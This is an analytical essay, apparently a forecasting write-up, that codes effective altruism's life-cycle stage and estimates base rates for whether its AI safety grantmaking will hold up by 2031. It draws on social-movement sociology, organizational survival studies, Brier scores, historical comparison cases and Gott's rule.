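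The date of bureaucratization depends on the test. If paid staff are enough, it began around 2012. If we also require professional grantmakers and separate, specialized organizations, 2017 is the natural date. Bloomsbury also requires the government to take official notice of the movement and try to cope with it. The attacks of 2026 arguably meet that test, which would put the start of the stage in 2026 rather than 2017. The 2017 date seems best, because by then EA would have kept running even if several of its founders had left.

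The table is weakest on participation, because CEA's published engagement tiers go back only to 2024. The evidence for the stages before 2022 therefore comes almost entirely from organizations, which leave better records than members do.

### The case that EA has been declining since 2022

On one coding, EA had bureaucratized by about 2017, peaked in the boom of 2021–22 and has been in decline since. EA lost money and reputation when FTX collapsed, and engagement with CEA fell for two years. According to CEA's Zach and Oscar, downward spirals after FTX posed a potentially existential risk to EA. While CEA was looking for a new chief executive, its board was open to different strategic directions. CEA did not publicly recommit itself to promoting EA's principles until August 2024.

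Several later facts also fit this coding. By early 2026 CEA was the last project left inside Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed much of the movement. 80,000 Hours has moved its effort from the EA community to AGI. CEA wanted seven people on its communications team by the end of 2025 but had three, after five hires and three departures. This was partly because damage to EA's reputation made some candidates nervous. An April Fools' post by a CEA staff member mocking people who call themselves merely "adjacent" to EA became one of the most popular posts ever on the Forum, which suggests the habit was common.

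Mauss's version suits this coding better than the modern one because it has a fragmentation stage, but the fit is still loose. In that stage, participants fall out over whether they have achieved their goals. EAs disagree about which goal deserves the most money, as they have since the start, and no large faction claims that the movement has finished its work. CEA and EA Funds have also merged, which is the opposite of fragmentation.

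The rapid growth of Coefficient Giving's AI grants is the biggest problem for this coding. A defender can fairly reply that the grants are one couple's decisions and aren't evidence about the movement. But if the movement can decline for four years while its largest funder increases its AI grants sixfold in two, then we can infer little about the grants from the movement's decline.

### The case that 2022 was a setback

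The rival coding also places EA in the bureaucratization stage by 2017 but keeps it there afterward. On this view, the collapse of FTX was a severe setback that the organizations survived, and growth resumed in 2025.

CEA's internal changes are the clearest evidence of bureaucratization. CEA set up its first in-house recruitment team in late 2024. During 2025, its operations team grew from 5 people to 16 and took charge of finance, legal work, human resources and property. In January 2026, CEA gained a director for EA Funds and a director of strategy, whose job includes measuring whether the programs work. Specialist functions like these are characteristic of the model's bureaucratization stage. EA Global also had its largest conference ever in 2025. Zach and Oscar say that CEA did not relax its formal admission rules to fill it, which suggests that demand was real.

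This side also includes volunteer activity. CEA helped revive several university groups, including Stanford's, and in 2025 a record number of organizations took part in the Forum's annual giving event. CEA reports that its projects to promote EA now attract more would-be partners than it can manage.

Tilly's work on revolutionary coalitions helps to explain what went wrong in 2022. He expected groups that had mobilized rapidly to demobilize rapidly too, because they had not built the organization to manage what they had gathered. The Future Fund, which opened and collapsed within 2022, fits this pattern well. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, which had taken years to build, kept making grants. So EA lost the part of its expansion that depended on one new donor and kept most of its older structure.

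The regrowth is weaker evidence, because CEA measured it in its own programs. For example, CEA improved the emails it sends to new subscribers to the EA Newsletter, which raised the click rate from 10.6 to 17.5 percent. A click is enough to put someone in the lowest engagement tier, so that tier could have grown without more people becoming interested in EA. The higher tiers grew by about as much, which is harder to explain this way because they require people to take a course or attend a conference. Even so, the growth in 2025 may only have made up for the losses of the previous two years.

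On balance, the second coding fits better, but not by much. It accounts for the new departments, conferences and grants, and under it 80,000 Hours' change of focus can be read as a decision about priorities. The first coding explains 2023 and 2024 well but requires discounting most of what happened afterwards.

### Where a recovery fits

Neither coding follows from the four stages alone, because none of them covers recovery. Christiansen therefore allows stages to overlap and movements to skip a stage, move backwards, or enter abeyance, a quiet period in which members concentrate on keeping the movement's identity and values alive. SDS, for example, declined and then reappeared in the early 2000s. Bloomsbury adds a revival stage, which some movements reach when they re-emerge in the same or a modified form.

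These amendments make the model more accurate but less informative. If a movement can return to earlier stages, a fall in engagement is consistent with continued decline, a return to bureaucratization, or a revival in a new form. EA in 2026 could be an example of any of the three. Calling 2025 a revival would also mean accepting that 2023–24 was a real decline, which a defender of the second coding would deny.

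A forecaster can limit the damage by deciding now what would count against each coding. The first coding would gain support if CEA's own programs met their growth targets while Forum activity stayed flat, new pledges made away from CEA's conferences fell, and university groups closed when their organizers graduated, since paid staff would then be sustaining a shrinking movement. Two more years of growth in activities CEA does not run would support the second. If engagement fell again in 2027 and 2028, the 2025 recovery would look like a temporary interruption of a decline.

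### What each coding implies for Question A

Question A is whether AI safety grants in 2031 will at least match their 2026 level. If EA has been declining since 2022, the answer is more likely to be no, but the reason depends on how the movement declines. Failure would leave fewer people to found and staff the organizations that receive grants. Repression could frighten donors. Success or mainstreaming could also reduce grants, because a funder that looks for neglected problems has less reason to pay once governments and companies do. With co-optation, however, grants could continue at the same level while achieving less.

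If EA is still bureaucratizing, the forecast question is more likely to resolve yes. Established organizations have payrolls, multi-year grants and staff whose job is to find the next grant, which make spending harder to cut. But spending surged in the comparison year, and a movement can remain in the bureaucratic stage for decades without matching its peak spending every year.

The choice of coding should therefore move the forecast only moderately. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives yes a 40 percent chance if the first coding is right and 55 percent if the second is. The model doesn't supply these numbers. A forecaster who finds the codings equally plausible would arrive at 47.5 percent, and becoming certain of either would shift that by only 7.5 points. A larger gap between the two numbers would require evidence that movements at these stages behave differently, which is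 a separate question from which stage EA is in.

### An elite movement that seldom protests

Sociologists built the model around movements that gather crowds and confront the authorities. Christiansen acknowledges that it works best for movements with clear political complaints, and gives Slow Food as one that fits poorly. Its members want people to eat differently, but they don't campaign to outlaw fast food and instead expect many individual choices to add up. Giving What We Can works similarly. Its members donate a tenth of their income and invite others to join them, which requires no new law. EA's AI policy work is more conventionally political, so the model may fit the AI commitment better than it fits the rest of the movement.

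Occupy Wall Street drew the crowds typical of the coalescence stage but never bureaucratized. It began in September 2011 with about a thousand protesters, and demonstrations spread to more than a thousand American cities and towns. Open Oregon points out that it never became a formal organization with paid staff, although the Los Angeles camp alone had a complicated structure of committees. EA departed from the usual pattern by acquiring offices, salaries and grant committees without ever having drawn crowds.

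That makes two of the model's signs unreliable for EA. EA never mobilized large numbers of people, so the end of mass mobilization cannot indicate its decline. Paid staff are also an ambiguous sign because EA treats a career as one of the main ways to do good. Replacing volunteers with employees changed the civil rights movement's methods, but a student who reads about AI risk and then takes a job at a safety laboratory is following a path EA has promoted since 80,000 Hours opened in 2011.

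A third sign, access to elites, came too early to mark a stage. EA began at Oxford, and by the time it had bureaucratized, the billionaire couple Tuna and Moskovitz were already its main supporters. Tilly's account of mobilization describes this situation better than the stages do. He defined mobilization as a group's gaining collective control over resources, and noted that a group can be rich while individuals control all its resources. Tuna and Moskovitz decide how much of their money Coefficient Giving can spend, and Anthropic's founders can withdraw their pledges. By Tilly's definition, EA has mobilized much less than its grant totals suggest. Its AI commitment could shrink because a few people change their minds, even while every organization in the movement is still growing.

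## Testing whether stage models predict anything

Placing EA in a stage helps a forecaster only if movements in that stage later behave differently from other movements. *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* (Kim, 2012) observes that sociologists have studied how movements emerge and grow much more than how they decline. Still, sociologists have argued for over a century about whether bureaucracy helps a movement survive or weakens it, and several have followed samples of organizations to see which succeeded and which closed.

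### What would count against the model

Occupy Wall Street and SDS are both counterexamples to a strict version of the four-stage model, in which every movement passes through all four stages in order. Christiansen's looser version allows for skipped and reversed stages, and for movements that reject formal organization on principle. His claim that most movements reach coalescence is nearly true by definition, because sociologists only call something a movement once people begin to act together.

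With all these allowances, nothing EA could do by 2031 would contradict the model. Because the model permits any ending at any time, it gives a forecaster no grounds for expecting one ending over another.

To be useful, a stage model has to imply something about probabilities, such as that bureaucratized movements are more likely to shrink over the next ten years than other movements of the same size and age. That could turn out to be false, and theorists disagree even about whether bureaucratization makes a movement more or less likely to shrink.

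### Does organization kill movements or preserve them?

Robert Michels gave the classic argument that formal organization corrupts movements. In *Political Parties* (1911), which drew mainly on the German Social Democrats, he argued that every large organization ends up in the hands of a few leaders, a pattern he called the iron law of oligarchy. Because the leaders owe their position to the organization, they start to protect it at the expense of the goals it was set up to pursue.

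Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash replied in 1966 that becoming cautious and oligarchic was only one possible outcome for a movement organization. It might also split, disappear, join a coalition or grow more radical, depending on its surroundings and internal structure. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010), which compares two American women's suffrage organizations between 1910 and 1930, supports their view. Whether and how much each organization responded to a hostile or favourable climate depended on its internal dynamics.

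Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward were closer to Michels. In Kim's summary, they argued in 1977 that movements lose strength when they spend scarce resources on maintaining an organization instead of on direct action. By contrast, Suzanne Staggenborg found in a 1988 study of the American pro-choice movement that paid leaders and formal structures helped organizations survive unfavourable conditions, although they also favoured conventional tactics such as lobbying.

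Staggenborg's 1989 comparison of two women's groups in Chicago helps explain the disagreement. According to *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994), one group set out to build a stable, well-funded organization. It became more centralized and bureaucratic, survived and won some changes in public policy, but narrowed its goals and became less able to adopt new tactics. The other group stayed informal and decentralized. It invented tactics, created an alternative institution and put new items on the first group's agenda. Staggenborg concluded that such informal groups are less likely to last.

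Piven and Cloward were mostly concerned with disruption and Staggenborg with survival, so both could be right. The same change can also help an organization in some ways and hurt it in others. Kleidman (1994), who compared the umbrella organizations of major American peace campaigns, expected professional staff to affect volunteers in several ways at once. Survival matters more than disruption for Question A, which is about grants. Even if Michels is right about EA, its funders could keep paying for AI safety work that had become timid.

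### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

William Gamson made the first systematic attempt to find out which kinds of group succeed. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he followed 53 American groups that challenged an opponent between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of some interest, and whether the people it represented gained new advantages.

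Giugni (1994) summarizes the results in *The outcomes of social movements*. Groups did better if they had a single demand rather than several, rewarded their members for taking part, or used violence, although suffering violence made success harder. Most relevant here, successful groups tended to be bureaucratic and centralized and to avoid splitting into factions.

This doesn't quite contradict a model in which bureaucratization comes before decline, since a bureaucratic group may win and then decline because it has less to do. But it counts against reading EA's new departments and managers as a symptom of failure.

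Critics mostly attacked Gamson's methods. He compared groups on one characteristic at a time, so he couldn't separate the effect of bureaucracy from the effects of whatever usually accompanied it. Morris Zelditch also objected that the cases were not independent. Many of the groups were trade unions, so a single change in labour law could have produced several of the successes Gamson counted.

Gamson published his full data, so others could reanalyze it. Steedly and Foley (1979) considered several characteristics together and found that success was most strongly associated with not trying to displace the opponent, followed by having allies, avoiding factions, keeping goals limited and being willing to use sanctions. Frey and colleagues (1992) analyzed three versions of the sample and again found that groups were less successful if they sought to displace their opponents or had factions. Jack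 Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis was the most damaging to Gamson's conclusions. He found that organization and tactics had no effect on whether a group succeeded, and that the timing of success was independent of both. He argued that groups won during broad national crises.

The finding about factions has held up better than the finding about bureaucracy, which the stage model depends on. Fifty-three groups are too few to settle the matter, but if Goldstone is right, a forecaster should spend less time on how EA is organized and more on the chance of a crisis that makes AI safety urgent for everyone.

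### Which organizations survive

Survival studies are closer to the question about EA. Most estimate a **hazard rate**, the probability that an organization closes in a given period if it was still open at the start. If 100 groups are open in January and 6 close by December, the hazard for that year is 6 percent. If 10 of the remaining 94 close the following year, it rises to 10.6 percent. If a life-cycle model is right, the hazard should rise like this at some point after bureaucratization. Hazard rate estimates also include organizations that are still open when a study ends. An average of completed lifespans would leave these out and make organizations seem shorter-lived than they are.

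The American peace movement of the late 1980s is a good test case because public interest in it fell sharply as the Cold War ended. Mary Anna Colwell started with a 1987 directory of 7,700 groups and removed foundations, research institutes and similar organizations. From those left, she selected all 492 with budgets of at least $30,000 and a random 5 percent of the others. In 1988, 411 groups answered her survey. By 1992, Colwell and Bond had confirmed that 57 of these had closed or stopped peace work, and they presumed another 33 defunct because they could not reach them by telephone or letter.

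That is 22 percent in four years. The figure for the whole movement was probably higher, since most peace groups were small and the survey deliberately oversampled large ones. Weighting the two samples by their share of the directory gives about 35 percent.

Kim did something similar with 177 environmental groups in North Carolina that had answered a survey in 2003. By January 2010, 35 of them were inactive. The table converts both sets of results into yearly hazards, with the simplifying assumption that the risk was constant. Of the 272 larger peace groups, 233 (85.7 percent) survived four years, which implies a yearly hazard of 3.8 percent, since 0.962 to the fourth power is about 0.857.

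| Groups | Number | Gone by the end | Yearly hazard | Implied chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace groups, budget of $30,000 or more (1988–92) | 272 | 14% | 3.8% | 82% |
| Other peace groups (1988–92) | 139 | 37% | 10.8% | 56% |
| Environmental groups with paid staff (2003–10) | 101 | 14% | 2.1% | 90% |
| Environmental groups run by volunteers (2003–10) | 76 | 28% | 4.5% | 79% |

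The more bureaucratic groups, those with more money and paid staff, died less often, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of the stage model would suggest. But paid staff made no detectable difference once Kim allowed for membership, budget, tactics and other differences, so this doesn't show that hiring staff protects a group. According to Kim, Minkoff's *The Organization of Survival* (1993), which covered women's and racial-ethnic organizations in the United States from 1955 to 1985, also found no significant link between the number of paid staff and the death rate. In the peace movement, small local groups with moderately professional staffing were more likely to die than those run entirely by volunteers.

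That last result comes from Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo (1995), who used the 1988 survey to explain which peace groups had disappeared by 1992. Their findings and the later studies give a rough idea of how age, size, funding and legitimacy affect a group's survival.

**Age** usually helps groups survive, but their risk of dying does not always fall steadily as they get older. Organizational ecologists, who study populations of organizations, expect new groups to die most often because they lack trust, contacts and experience. Edwards and Marullo found that the risk was highest in adolescence instead, which fits the idea that a new group can live for a while on its founders' enthusiasm and initial money. Walker and McCarthy (2010), in *Legitimacy, Strategy, and Resources in the Survival of Community-Based Organizations*, followed groups in low- and moderate-income American communities from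 1990 to 2004 and found that older ones survived better. In Kim's sample, age no longer had a significant effect after the other adjustments, except among volunteer-run groups.

*Paradise Lost?* (2009) reports the result most favourable to a life cycle. Death rates of American communes from 1609 to 1965 showed strong effects of both maturation, which lowers the risk of death as an organization ages, and senescence, which raises it. But communes house their members, so the result may not carry over to effective altruism. The risk also depended on age, which can be measured without assigning any stages.

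**Larger organizations** were more likely to survive in most of these studies. In Kim's full model, an organization with twice as many members had about 25 percent lower odds of closing. Edwards and Marullo also found that small groups were more likely to die, and that the ones that did tended to lack a minimum of structure and resources.

Walker and McCarthy found that groups benefited considerably from outside money and gained a further advantage from raising even a small amount from ordinary supporters. They also found that belonging to a national or regional network helped groups mainly by bringing in resources. An AI safety organization with one large grant from Coefficient Giving has outside money but often lacks small donors.

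**Legitimacy** is harder to measure. Edwards and Marullo thought it particularly important for national peace groups to focus broadly on peace and avoid discrediting public associations. EA had such an association with Bankman-Fried, and its main organizations survived. Walker and McCarthy estimated that local legitimacy had a sizable benefit, but the estimate was only marginally significant.

Ecologists also propose a different explanation, that an organization's risk of failure depends on how many similar organizations there are. In a study of American labour unions, Carroll and Hannan found that unions failed less often as they became more numerous, because each new union made unions seem more normal. Beyond a certain number, they failed more often because they competed for the same members and money. AI safety groups have multiplied quickly, so this theory would predict more failures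 among them if grants stopped growing, whatever stage EA had reached. Kim found mixed evidence for the theory. Location may also matter less than the theory implies. *The Local Embedding of Community-Based Organizations*, by Vermeulen, Minkoff and van der Meer, found that neighbourhood conditions had little influence on the failure of immigrant organizations in Amsterdam.

All these estimates are less reliable than they look. Kim's model for groups with paid staff used 12 variables to explain 14 closures, so the results could have changed if a few different groups had closed. In the peace surveys, groups that answered in 1992 reported that the Gulf War had affected them more than events in the Soviet bloc, but any group that had closed because the Cold War ended could not answer.

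None of the studies tests the stages, either. They follow organizations, but a movement can continue after most of its organizations close, or lose its purpose while they all stay open. Among the larger peace groups, median spending rose from $85,000 in 1988 to $110,700 in 1992, while median membership fell from 1,500 to 1,000. Weaker groups dropping out may explain part of this, but the figures show that money and participation can move in opposite directions during a movement's decline.

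### How far one sign should move a forecast

Bureaucratization could come before most declines and still be nearly useless as a warning, because many movements bureaucratize and then remain stable. The following numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical set of 200 movements, 100 decline within ten years and 100 do not. Ninety of those that decline bureaucratize first, and 80 of the others bureaucratize too. A forecaster who knows nothing about a movement gives it a 50 percent chance of decline. Learning that the movement has bureaucratized raises the estimate to 53 percent, because 90 of the 170 bureaucratized movements decline.

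So a textbook could truthfully report that nine out of ten declining movements had bureaucratized first, and this would raise the forecast probability of decline by only three percentage points. Case studies of famous declines leave out the necessary comparison with movements that did not decline. To raise the probability from 50 to 75 percent, a sign would have to be three times as common among movements that decline as among those that don't. In this example, *not* having bureaucratized is more informative, since only 10 of the 30 movements that don't bureaucratize decline, but EA has already bureaucratized on either coding.

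The **Brier score** measures how much such information improves forecasts. To calculate it, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Because the error is squared, confident mistakes raise the score much more than mild ones. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

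In the invented example, a forecaster who ignored bureaucratization and said 50 percent for all 200 movements would score 0.25. One who said 53 percent for the bureaucratized movements and 33 percent for the others would score 0.245. The improvement is so small that a researcher would need roughly 750 independent movements to distinguish it from luck with reasonable confidence, and Gamson had 53.

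### A fair test

A forecast that always says 50 percent is too easy to beat, because most movements look much the same from one year to the next. Suppose that 90 percent of growing movements are still growing a year later, and 90 percent of shrinking ones are still shrinking. A forecaster who knows only these rates, and always gives a 90 percent chance of no change, would get a Brier score of 0.09. The stage model would have to score below that to be worth using.

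A fair comparison would go roughly as follows.

1. Choose the movements from a list that somebody compiled before the outcomes were known, such as an old directory or a newspaper index. *Movement Emergence and Success* criticizes movement scholars for relying heavily on case studies of major movements, which amounts to choosing cases by how they turned out. The list needs to include movements that nobody remembers.
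2. Pick a date for each movement, and give two coders only the documents that existed by then. They should assign a stage without knowing what happened next, and the researchers should report how often they agreed.
3. Use one outcome for all the movements, such as whether spending five years later was at least as high after inflation.
4. Estimate from earlier decades how often movements in each stage met that outcome, and use those frequencies as forecasts for later decades. Holding back whole decades, rather than random movements, partly answers Zelditch's objection that one event can decide several cases.
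5. Compare the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: one from the stages, one that assumes next year will resemble this one, and one that uses only age, size and recent growth.

The stage model is most likely to beat an assumption of no change over five or ten years, when that assumption becomes less reliable, and at turning points, when it always fails. But the model would have done poorly at EA's two recent turning points. In October 2022, neither the stages nor the recent trend indicated that FTX customers' money was missing. At the end of 2024, both would have pointed to further decline, just before engagement recovered. Two cases are a weak test, but there are no obvious cases where the model would have succeeded.

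Some gap between the 40 and 55 percent forecasts in the earlier illustration for Question A is reasonable without any stage model, since something that is shrinking now is more likely to be smaller later. But Question A is about grants, which have multiplied since 2024 whether EA is coded as "bureaucratizing" or "declining". A forecaster should therefore estimate the trend from the grants and the risk of closure from the organizations' size and funding sources. After that, the choice of label should move the forecast by no more than a few points.

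## Choosing comparable movements and deriving a base rate

The choice of stage should move the forecast by only a few points, so most of the starting probability has to come from elsewhere. One source is the record of similar movements. A forecaster lists movements that were once in EA's position, counts how many went on to do well, and uses that share as a base rate. However, different defensible lists produce base rates ranging from 17 percent to more than half.

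### How the choice of cases settles the answer

EA belongs to many reference classes. It is an intellectual movement that began at an elite university, a community whose most famous supporter committed fraud, and a set of charities that depend heavily on one couple. Each description suggests different precedents. A narrow class contains movements more like EA, but too few to estimate a base rate with confidence, and broadening the class adds many cases that may have little in common with EA.

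The base rate depends just as much on which outcome the forecaster chooses. Nuño Sempere (2019), a forecasting researcher, took a random quarter of Wikipedia's list of social movements, read each movement's page and scored it from 0 to 2 on several questions. He judged 48 percent of the movements clear successes as communities, but only 16 percent had clearly brought about the change they wanted. Counting partial and ambiguous successes raises the figures to 84 and 56 percent. Sempere relied partly on gut feeling, and Wikipedia's list leaves out movements that nobody wrote about.

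Comparisons between movements are also unreliable. The Sentience Institute, which studies social change, advises giving less weight to general theories of what makes movements succeed, because sociologists have found that these theories don't hold consistently across cases.

### Five movements that declined after a scandal

JWS (2025), in *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline*, chose a much narrower class. JWS, who writes on the EA Forum under those initials, is not a historian and worked from memory, internet searches and a language model's suggestions. To qualify, a movement had to meet four criteria:

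1. It began and grew among an academic or intellectual elite.
2. It gained influence indirectly, by persuading people, and did not openly seek power.
3. A scandal or similar event, at least partly of its own making, badly damaged its reputation.
4. It then went through a period of retrenchment and disillusionment.

New Atheism formed around bestselling books that Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett, Sam Harris and Christopher Hitchens published between 2004 and 2007. In 2011 the blogger Rebecca Watson described an unwelcome proposition she had received in a lift during an atheist conference. Dawkins belittled her complaint, and the quarrel grew into a lasting split over social justice. JWS dates the movement's decline from then.

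The political scientist Steven Kettell also blames infighting, but in *Whatever happened to new atheism* he traces it to the word "atheism", which people of any politics could adopt. The word united them until America's culture wars forced them to decide what else they stood for. His evidence also suggests a later decline. Tens of thousands of people attended an atheist rally in Washington in 2012, and Google searches for New Atheism stayed high until early 2014. An observer in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that the movement had survived its scandal, which is a reason not to read too much into EA's growth in 2025.

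The Saint-Simonians were followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French thinker who wanted science and industry to remake society. After he died in 1825, his disciples Bazard and Enfantin quarrelled over whether to pursue politics or moral and spiritual change, and Enfantin withdrew with his followers to a commune at Ménilmontant. In August 1832 he and other leaders went on trial for offences against public morality. Bidoun's *Free Love, Funny Costumes and a Canal at Suez* describes them entering the courtroom in brightly coloured costumes, chanting hymns of brotherhood and love.

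JWS is too harsh in saying that the movement then withered and left little mark on history, apart from a possible part in the Suez Canal. *Saint-Simonians*, an encyclopedia article on the revolutions of 1848, agrees that the movement's unity ended with the retreat and the trial, but reports that by 1848 Saint-Simonians were in the education ministry, the revolutionary press, and the offices of banks and railways. This error is a reason to be cautious about JWS's other summaries.

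Technocracy was a North American movement led by Howard Scott, who wanted engineers to run a unified continent and replace prices with energy certificates. It peaked early in the Great Depression. In 1932 Scott's former colleagues at Columbia University publicly disowned him, and in January 1933 he answered his critics with a vague, jargon-filled speech that drew more criticism. Factions had split the movement by 1936. Meanwhile the New Deal steadied American capitalism, and the collapse of the price system that the Technocrats had predicted did not happen. JWS sees this as a warning for AI safety if AGI has not arrived by the mid-2030s. That danger would mostly come too late to affect a forecast for 2031.

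Frank Buchman, a Lutheran minister who sought to reform individuals' morals, created Moral Re-Armament and recruited heavily at universities. People in Britain called it the Oxford Group. In 1936 Buchman told an interviewer that he thanked heaven for Hitler as a defence against communism, which appalled many of his supporters. In 1938 he renamed the movement Moral Re-Armament, which split it, and a close ally left in 1941. It then declined slowly and had stopped operating in the United States by the end of the 1960s.

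JWS counts only one of the five movements, the Quakers, as having recovered. In 1656 James Nayler, a prominent Quaker, entered Bristol imitating Christ's entry into Jerusalem. The authorities punished him severely for blasphemy, and in 1662 Parliament passed an act against the Quakers' practices. George Fox, the founder, gave the movement more structure, and in 1666, while he was in prison, other leaders drew up stricter rules for members. The Quakers later won legal toleration and considerable influence in the American colonies.

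### What one recovery in five is worth

One in five is 20 percent, but so small a sample can't support a figure that definite. A common correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible recovery rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before any cases come in. If *s* of *n* movements recovered, the estimate becomes

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With one recovery in five cases, the formula gives 2/7, or about 29 percent. It in effect adds two imaginary movements, one that recovered and one that didn't, which raises the estimate by nine percentage points because there are only five real cases. The 90 percent interval for the true rate runs from roughly 6 to 58 percent, so recovery could be anywhere from very unlikely to more likely than not.

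The result also depends on the Quakers, whom JWS calls the worst match of the five. They were not clearly an elite movement, their decline was partly due to persecution, and it is debatable whether Nayler's ride was the single great scandal that the third criterion requires. Excluding them leaves four movements, none of which recovered, and lowers the estimate to 1/6, or 17 percent.

The Quakers may not have declined. JWS reports that they had tens of thousands of members by the 1660s, after Nayler's disgrace, and gives no figures for a fall in membership. If they grew throughout, they withstood the scandal without a decline to recover from, so they fail the fourth criterion.

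That criterion is the study's biggest weakness as a source of base rates. JWS included only movements that had visibly declined, so a movement that went through a scandal without declining could never enter the sample. The 29 percent is therefore only the rate at which elite movements recover *once they are declining after a scandal*. When a commenter objected that EA's conferences were growing, JWS acknowledged that the post assumed decline and was about what would follow from it.

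It is unclear whether EA meets the criterion, just as it is unclear what stage EA is in. A commenter who works on EA in the Netherlands gave approximate numbers of people who had completed introductory courses there: 45 in 2021, 402 in 2022, 298 in 2023 and 190 in 2024. The number fell by more than half from an unusually high peak in 2022, but in 2024 it was still about four times the 2021 level. The commenter also described Dutch pledges to give as strong. If 2022 is coded as a setback, JWS's five movements are the wrong comparison.

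JWS also tried to leave out movements that the state or other enemies had destroyed, which removed quite a few candidates. But some of the movements that remained had also faced state repression: France prosecuted the Saint-Simonians, Canada banned Technocracy from 1940 to 1943, and Parliament legislated against the Quakers. JWS therefore had to judge how much of the damage the state had done. The exclusion makes the base rate too optimistic for any movement that may face serious repression, and that possibility has been harder to ignore since the Trump administration's attacks of autumn 2026.

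### Adding other movements

*Why do social movements fail* (Sempere, 2019) covers two more failures, neither of which followed a scandal like FTX. Sempere set himself a time limit and presented the causes he found as possibilities.

General Semantics, which Alfred Korzybski led from 1938, aimed to improve human reasoning and so the world, much as the rationalists do now. Sempere suspects that its courses didn't work. Its institute and its magazine became organizations that competed for the same money, and the movement lost momentum after Korzybski died. S. I. Hayakawa, a leading figure, predicted that the movement's society would survive as long as its subject did, because it was not built around one man. He became its president, then left to run a university. In 2003 the institute considered joining Texas Christian University to survive.

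The Spanish Enlightenment was well organized, with local societies that promoted reform. Its members had the support of King Carlos III but no lasting hold on power. When Napoleon invaded, many took posts in the new administration, and most Spaniards came to see them as traitors. After the French defeat, Fernando VII exiled much of the elite. Sempere's main lesson was that a movement should not align itself completely with the losing side of a political battle. JWS considered "the Enlightenment" too broad to count as a movement.

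Neither movement recovered, so adding both to the five lowers the estimate to 22 percent. A commenter on JWS's post proposed a case that would raise the estimate, the society that became the RSPCA, Britain's main animal welfare charity. After an initial burst of fundraising, the society lost momentum and closed its office, and its main employee went to jail for its debts. It recovered after the future Queen Victoria and her mother took a liking to it. The table shows how much the choice of cases changes the estimate, using the same formula throughout.

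| Cases | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWS's five movements | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6–58% |
| The five without the Quakers | 0 of 4 | 17% | 1–45% |
| The five plus Sempere's two | 1 of 7 | 22% | 5–47% |
| The five plus the RSPCA | 2 of 6 | 38% | 13–66% |
| The five, if success means that an organization still exists | 3 of 5 | 57% | 27–85% |
| Sempere's random sample, success as a community | 12 of 25 | 48% | 33–64% |

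The sample size in the last row is inferred from Sempere's percentages. In the row before it, Technocracy and Moral Re-Armament count as successes because each still has a small organization, though Moral Re-Armament is now called Initiatives for Change. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Movement collapse* uses "collapse" both for movements that go extinct and for those that lose most of their potential. Separating these two outcomes doubles the estimate from these five cases.

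These counts also have no deadline. Another commenter on JWS's post asked the AI model Claude for random movements that had started at least a century ago. None of eight, none of five or three of eight still existed, depending on how one treats movements that had achieved their goals. A language model's picks are not a random sample, but the commenter is right that most movements end eventually. One survivor in five over a century or more is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a scandal, and weaker evidence about the next five years.

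The details of the cases may be more useful than the counts. JWS noted that a dominant leader discredited the movement in three of the five cases, and thought EA was safer because it has no such leader. EA's nearest equivalent is its reliance on a major funder. The Spanish reformers depended on a sympathetic king, which reminded one commenter on *Why do social movements fail* of EA's reliance on Open Philanthropy. JWS drew the same comparison with Good Ventures. A forecaster might reasonably raise the estimate for EA's organizations, which can outlast a disgraced individual, and lower it for AI grants, which depend on very few people. The size of these adjustments is a matter of judgement, because seven cases are too few to determine it.

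### A baseline that uses only age

A forecaster who distrusts all these lists can ignore other movements and use only EA's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for this in 1993. It assumes that we are observing something at a random point in its life, so that the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Something that has lasted *T* years will last at least *Y* more if that fraction is no greater than T/(T + Y). Since all fractions are equally likely, the probability of this is also

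T / (T + Y)

EA is 17 years old, counting from the start of Giving What We Can in 2009. The rule gives it a 63 percent chance (17/27) of lasting another ten years and a 77 percent chance (17/22) of lasting another five. Its chance of lasting another century is about 15 percent (17/117). That is slightly lower than the one in five that JWS found among scandal-hit movements, which is another sign that those cases reflect the passage of time more than the effects of scandal.

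The rule avoids the choice of cases but still requires a start date. Counting from the 2011 vote on the name lowers the ten-year figure to 60 percent. The figure is 52 percent for EA's AI grantmaking, which began in 2015, and 29 percent if we treat the movement that emerged from the FTX collapse as a new one, now four years old.

A more serious problem is that people seldom ask how long something will last at a random moment in its life. One hour into a marriage, Gott's rule gives the couple an even chance of separating within the next hour, which is absurd because the wedding guests know they are seeing the very beginning. A crisis creates the opposite bias. If movements tend to have their worst scandals near the end, someone who starts wondering about EA's future *because* FTX has failed is probably looking at a later point in its life than a random observer would be. Because the rule uses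 only a movement's age, its estimate of EA's chance of lasting another ten years would have risen from 55 percent in late 2021 to 57 percent in late 2022, just after the collapse.

For a movement aged 17, Gott's rule implies a 63 percent chance of surviving the next decade, with a yearly risk of ending that starts at about 6 percent and falls as the movement gets older. If a crisis doubled that risk for the whole decade, the chance of survival would drop to 40 percent, the square of 63 percent. Four years after FTX, much of any extra risk has presumably passed, so 40 percent is probably too low. But Gott's rule assumes the movement is observed at a random moment, and December 2026 isn't one, given the hostile officials in Washington and new fortunes at Anthropic.

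Gott's rule also sets a very low bar for survival. A movement of a few hundred people who still gave a tenth of their income in 2036 would meet it, even if they made no AI grants.

### When the project outlives the name

Conversely, EA could fade while its AI safety work continues. JWS expected something like such a fading, with people gradually ceasing to identify with EA while its institutions lingered. Several of the failed movements left something behind.

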